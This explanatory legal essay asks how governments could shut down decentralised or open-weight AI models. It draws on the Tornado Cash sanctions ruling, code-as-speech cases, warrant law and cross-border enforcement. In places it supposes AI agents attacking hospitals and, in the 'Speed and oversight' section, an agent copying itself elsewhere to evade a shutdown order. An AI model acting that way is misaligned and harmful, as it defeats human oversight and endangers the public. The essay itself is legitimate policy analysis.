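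In August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, which North Korean hackers had used to launder stolen money. The sanctions made it illegal for Americans to deal with its website or with dozens of its smart contracts, including the pools. Treasury relied mainly on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law that lets the president block property in which a foreign country or national has an interest.

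Six users sued. One of them had used the service to donate to Ukraine's war effort without Russian hackers tracing the gift to him. In November 2024 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, ruled in their favour. It reasoned as follows:

1. The 1977 Act lets the government block only property.
2. Property means something a person can own, and an owner has at least some control over it, such as the right to keep other people out.
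3. Nobody can control the unchangeable pools or keep anyone from using them, so nobody can own them.
4. Treasury therefore had no power under the Act to block them.

Treasury pointed out that its regulations count contracts and services as property. The court answered that a contract needs two parties, and that the pools were tools for providing a service rather than a service themselves. A lower court had compared the pools to a vending machine, which makes an offer to anyone with coins, but Willett replied that a vending machine has an owner who can unplug it.

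Treasury removed Tornado Cash from the list in March 2025, and a federal judge in Texas then barred it from enforcing the old listing.

While the sanctions lasted, they reduced use without ending it. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, found that the money flowing into Tornado Cash fell by 68 percent in the 30 days after the listing. Americans could no longer legally use the service, GitHub took down the project's code for a time, and companies that connect users to Ethereum blocked requests from its website. But the pools kept running, so the North Korean hackers could still withdraw their money. Use later recovered, and press reports put deposits at nearly $2 billion in the first half of 2024, more than in the whole of 2023. Elliptic, another tracing company, reported in March 2024 that the hackers had returned to Tornado Cash after the authorities seized a rival service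 they had been using.

Prosecutors have also charged developers of Tornado Cash. A Dutch court convicted one, Alexey Pertsev, of money laundering in May 2024. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted another, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmitting business, but could not agree on charges of conspiring to launder money and to violate sanctions. The sanctions charge alleges that he kept operating the service after Treasury sanctioned it, according to Protos' *DOJ seeks October retrial for Tornado Cash dev Roman Storm*. Protos' *Judge can't decide if Roman Storm should be acquitted* reports his lawyers' argument that the government's theory "would criminalize the publication of decentralized software".

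The lawyers also cite a March 2026 Supreme Court ruling that an internet provider is not liable for its customers' copyright infringement merely because it knows about it. CVJ.CH's *Tornado Cash* reports that the judge has postponed the retrial on the two undecided charges to April 26, 2027, and has not yet ruled on Storm's request to overturn his conviction.

### What carries over to an AI network

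The computers that maintain Ethereum all process the same smart contracts, so no owner can remove the Tornado Cash pools from their computer and stay on the network. A model, by contrast, runs only where somebody has chosen to run it, and that person can delete the weights and keep strangers from using the machine. *Van Loon* would therefore be little help to someone running a copy.

The ruling fits the model as a whole better. Once a developer has published the weights, it can't stop people from using them, so opponents of sanctions on "the model" could argue that nobody owns it. The government might reply that the developer still holds copyright in the weights, but it is unsettled whether they qualify. The 1977 Act also has an exception for "informational materials", which judges relied on in 2020 to block restrictions on TikTok. No court has decided whether the exception covers weights.

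The ruling would also be less useful to a network whose organisers have kept some control. According to BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash*, a law firm's analysis, many organisations behind decentralised services have kept such control, and the court's reasoning would not apply to them. BeeNet, whose operator runs a central gateway, is an obvious AI example. Mesh LLM is a less clear case, because the project runs two relays that many of its users could do without.

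This distinction could encourage developers to give up control. Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* warns that developers who make a smart contract upgradeable may bring it back within Treasury's authority. Similarly, a peer-to-peer AI project that kept an emergency off-switch might be easier to sanction than one that had removed it. Storm's prosecution may discourage developers from giving up control, since the government's case rests on the fact that he maintained the service and made money from it, even though he could not control the pools.

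*Van Loon* interpreted one statute, not the Constitution. Willett suggested that Congress might update the 1977 law to cover newer technology. Congress could also regulate machines that run a particular model, which would not depend on anyone owning the model.

### Whether publishing weights is speech

A law against publishing a model's weights would have to satisfy the First Amendment's protection of free speech. An order to stop running the model raises the issue less directly because it doesn't prevent anyone from sharing the weights. A company ordered to stop could still argue that the model's answers are speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida said she was not prepared to treat a chatbot's output as speech at that stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death.

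The best-known authority for treating code as speech is *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*. Daniel Bernstein, a professor, wanted to publish an encryption program, and export rules required him to get a licence first. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for him two to one. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code, the form of a program that people write and read, to explain their ideas and test each other's work. It left open whether object code, the form that a computer executes, is also speech. The Ninth Circuit then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case and never reheard it, so *Bernstein* is influential but not binding.

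The Third Circuit, whose area includes New Jersey, took a narrower view in February 2026. The company Defense Distributed publishes files for making guns on 3D printers. New Jersey makes it a crime to give such files to anyone in the state who is not a registered or licensed gun manufacturer. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, Judge Krause (2026) wrote that the First Amendment does not cover purely functional code at all, just as robbing a bank is not speech even though it might be a good way to teach someone how to do it.

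Under her test, a court should consider:

- whether the code is in a form meant for people or for machines;
- how people use it;
- who is communicating with whom;
- whether its purpose is to do something, to express an idea, or both;
- what it communicates, if anything.

The court never applied the test to the gun files. The company's complaint didn't explain what most of them contained, and the company had turned down a chance to add the details.

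There are reasonable arguments both for and against protecting weights. *The Kill Switch Was the Preview*, an essay by the technology entrepreneur Granier, calls them "the maximally functional artifact" because their whole value lies in what they do when someone runs them. People can't read billions of numbers as they would read source code, and most people who download a model want to use it. But researchers also examine weights to find out how a model represents ideas, and a laboratory may publish them so that others can check its results. Because the test depends on context, the laboratory might have a good claim to protection even if a company selling downloads of the same file did not.

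The government could regulate weights even if they are speech. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit, which covers New York, assumed that source code and object code could be speech when programmers share them, but it upheld a ban on distributing a program that unlocked DVDs because the law targeted what the program did, not any idea it expressed. A rule about models that can attack hospitals might survive for the same reason. A requirement to get permission before publishing would be harder to defend, because courts are especially suspicious of restraints imposed in advance.

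No court has decided whether model weights are speech. Defense Distributed (2026) has asked the U.S. Supreme Court to take its case, arguing that the appeals courts now disagree about when the First Amendment covers code. The docket for *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026) records the petition on August 10. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) argues that the Third Circuit's ruling improved technology companies' chances even though Defense Distributed lost, because the court accepted that the First Amendment can protect some code.

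### Software on other people's computers

Suppose 10,000 Americans have a copy of a dangerous model, and nearly all of them use it to summarise documents. Officials would normally need a warrant to enter their computers and delete the model. A judge can issue one if there is probable cause to believe that a computer contains evidence of a crime, something illegal to possess, or something used or intended for use in a crime.

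A computer's owner doesn't have to be a suspect. In 1978 the US Supreme Court upheld a police search of a student newspaper's offices for photographs of an assault, although nobody suspected the newspaper of a crime. But officials must connect the particular computer to a crime. They could do so for a machine that an AI agent was using to attack a hospital, but not for an accountant's laptop that merely contained the same model.

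The FBI's botnet warrants would be a poor guide to shutting down a decentralised AI system. Federal criminal procedure lets one judge authorise remote searches across the country when hackers have damaged computers without permission in at least five judicial districts, but a model that the owner installed on purpose has not damaged the computer. The same rule allows remote searches when someone has used technology to hide a computer's location, which might apply to some computers in a peer-to-peer network. Officials would still need evidence linking those computers to a crime.

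Like an order under the FRONTIER Act, an injunction (a court order to do or stop doing something) would probably not bind a stranger who had merely downloaded the same file. The government would have to find out who the owners are and sue them.

Congress could make it illegal to possess or run a named model. A warrant could then cover any computer that probably contained a copy. Owners would need notice of the ban and time to comply before they could be punished. A judge would expect officials to specify which computers they would enter and what they would delete. A program that looked only for one file would be easier to justify than one that searched the whole disk.

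American law sometimes allows governments to destroy the property of people who have done nothing wrong. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), the Supreme Court upheld a Virginia law that let officials order landowners to cut down cedar trees harbouring a fungus that was ruining nearby apple orchards. The state did not have to pay for the trees, but officials had to investigate first, and the owners could appeal to a court. A shutdown law for private machines could have similar conditions, though inspecting thousands of laptops would be harder than inspecting trees.

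The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 may already allow British ministers to order the deletion of an AI model from privately owned computers. It lets them make emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, including loss of life and disruption to health services or energy supplies. The regulations can ban particular activities and allow officials to confiscate or destroy property, with or without compensation. Ministers must believe that existing laws would be too slow or might not be effective enough. The regulations lapse seven days after ministers present them to Parliament unless both Houses approve them, and after 30 days in any case, although ministers can make new ones. No government has ever used this power, and a court might find that deleting a model from thousands of home computers was disproportionate.

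A court may be able to act against an AI agent even if nobody admits to operating it. Microsoft has repeatedly sued unknown botnet operators as "John Does" and obtained orders making other companies hand over the web addresses that the botnets used. A federal court can also order an uninvolved company to help carry out the court's orders, provided the burden is reasonable. If an agent was committing crimes from a rented server, the government could use such an order to make the server company switch the agent off. The government would still have to show that the agent, or whoever was behind it, had broken a law.

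### A model hosted in three countries

Imagine that one company in the United States, one in Britain and one in an uncooperative country all host the same open-weight model.

The US government could get a warrant for the American company's servers if someone was using them to commit crimes. If the model was merely dangerous, the legal basis would be much weaker. Rozenshtein thinks weights are the part of an AI system that export controls fit best. But the controls largely exempt published weights, so for an open-weight model the government would have to rely on the doubtful claim that remote use counts as an export. If the government had valid authority over the company, its order could cover servers the company ran abroad, although another country's law might forbid the company to comply.

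Britain has no specific power to shut down the British host's model. Ministers could try the emergency regulations or a national security direction to the data centre. Police could seize servers that criminals were using. An American official could not give the British company orders unless it also did business in the United States, but the two governments could coordinate their orders so that users didn't move from one host to the other.

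Neither government can directly order the third host to stop. The United States could forbid Americans to sell it chips, process its payments or rent it servers. *Van Loon* would not prevent this, because an ordinary company is clearly an entity that can own property. If the host's web address ended in .com, an American court could seize the address, since an American company manages .com addresses. The host could move to another address, and it might find Chinese suppliers for chips, payment processing and servers.

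The host might agree to block users from countries that objected. Defense Distributed similarly refuses to send its gun files to unlicensed people in New Jersey or to anyone outside the United States. People could get round such a block by disguising their location, and it would not stop users elsewhere from attacking American or British targets.

American or British officials could try to remotely disable servers in a third country. International law generally forbids a state from enforcing its laws on another state's territory without that state's consent. A state can sometimes plead necessity if breaking the rule is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger. No international court has considered whether a dangerous AI model would qualify as such a danger. The third country might also treat the operation as an attack.

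Governments have few agreed channels for asking one another for help. About 80 countries, not including China or Russia, belong to the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, which requires each member to keep a contact point open day and night. Members use these contact points mainly to preserve and share evidence, which could help identify the customer behind an agent.

The United States and China have since agreed on their own channel for AI incidents. The US government announced it on September 25, 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, along with a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios. The Chinese government's statement a day later called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". If a model on a server in Shanghai were attacking American hospitals, American officials could now report it through the channel, but the Chinese government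 would still decide whether to order the host to stop. The channel would help little if the server were in a third country that ignored both governments.

### Speed and oversight

The case for letting officials act before a hearing is that delay could make an order useless. If they had to warn a host and wait, its customers could download the weights, and an agent could copy itself elsewhere. A public explanation of the danger might also show attackers how to exploit it. Many Americans are worried enough to support strong measures. Klaassen and Frazier cite a September poll in which six in ten adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity, and half wanted to pause its development.

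The June order to Anthropic shows why critics want limits. Rozenshtein notes that the administration reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to stop working with Anthropic. Without published reasons or standards, it is hard to rule out that officials acted out of hostility, though these facts don't prove it.

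Both sides of the dispute want limits on any government power to block AI models. Days before the order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessors found its risks unacceptable, with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Rozenshtein thinks Congress should set standards and a process if the government is going to switch models on and off.

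Granier sees open-weight models as a different safeguard, because people who can run them themselves are less exposed to a government that abuses its control over closed models. But these models protect a criminal just as well as a newspaper that officials want to silence, so they can't replace rules about when officials may act.

Ordinary lawsuits are too slow to supply those rules in an emergency. The Tornado Cash users won 27 months after Treasury first sanctioned the service. New Jersey's attorney general threatened Defense Distributed with legal action in July 2018, and the company took its files off its website within days. More than seven years later, the Third Circuit upheld the dismissal of the company's lawsuit without deciding whether the files were speech.

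Other emergency powers combine immediate action with quick review. An American judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing from the other side, but it normally expires within 14 days. In national security cases, the attorney general can approve emergency surveillance and then has seven days to apply to a court. A shutdown order could likewise end automatically unless a judge extended it, and the judge could examine classified evidence in private. The AI Kill Switch Act allows an appeal to a court but sets no such expiry date for orders.

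Review of a shutdown order is harder for a decentralised system because the people affected may not know about the order or have much reason to fight it. Anthropic can hire lawyers the day it receives an order. Someone who loses a free model on a home computer probably won't sue, even if thousands of others have lost it too. A law covering private machines could require public notice and provide funding for a lawyer to argue for the absent owners.

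It could also make officials choose measures they can undo. If a judge finds that an order was unlawful, a host can turn its service back on and an internet provider can reconnect a customer. But if a hospital has spent months retraining a model on its own records and officials delete the only copy, the hospital can't recover that model by winning its case.
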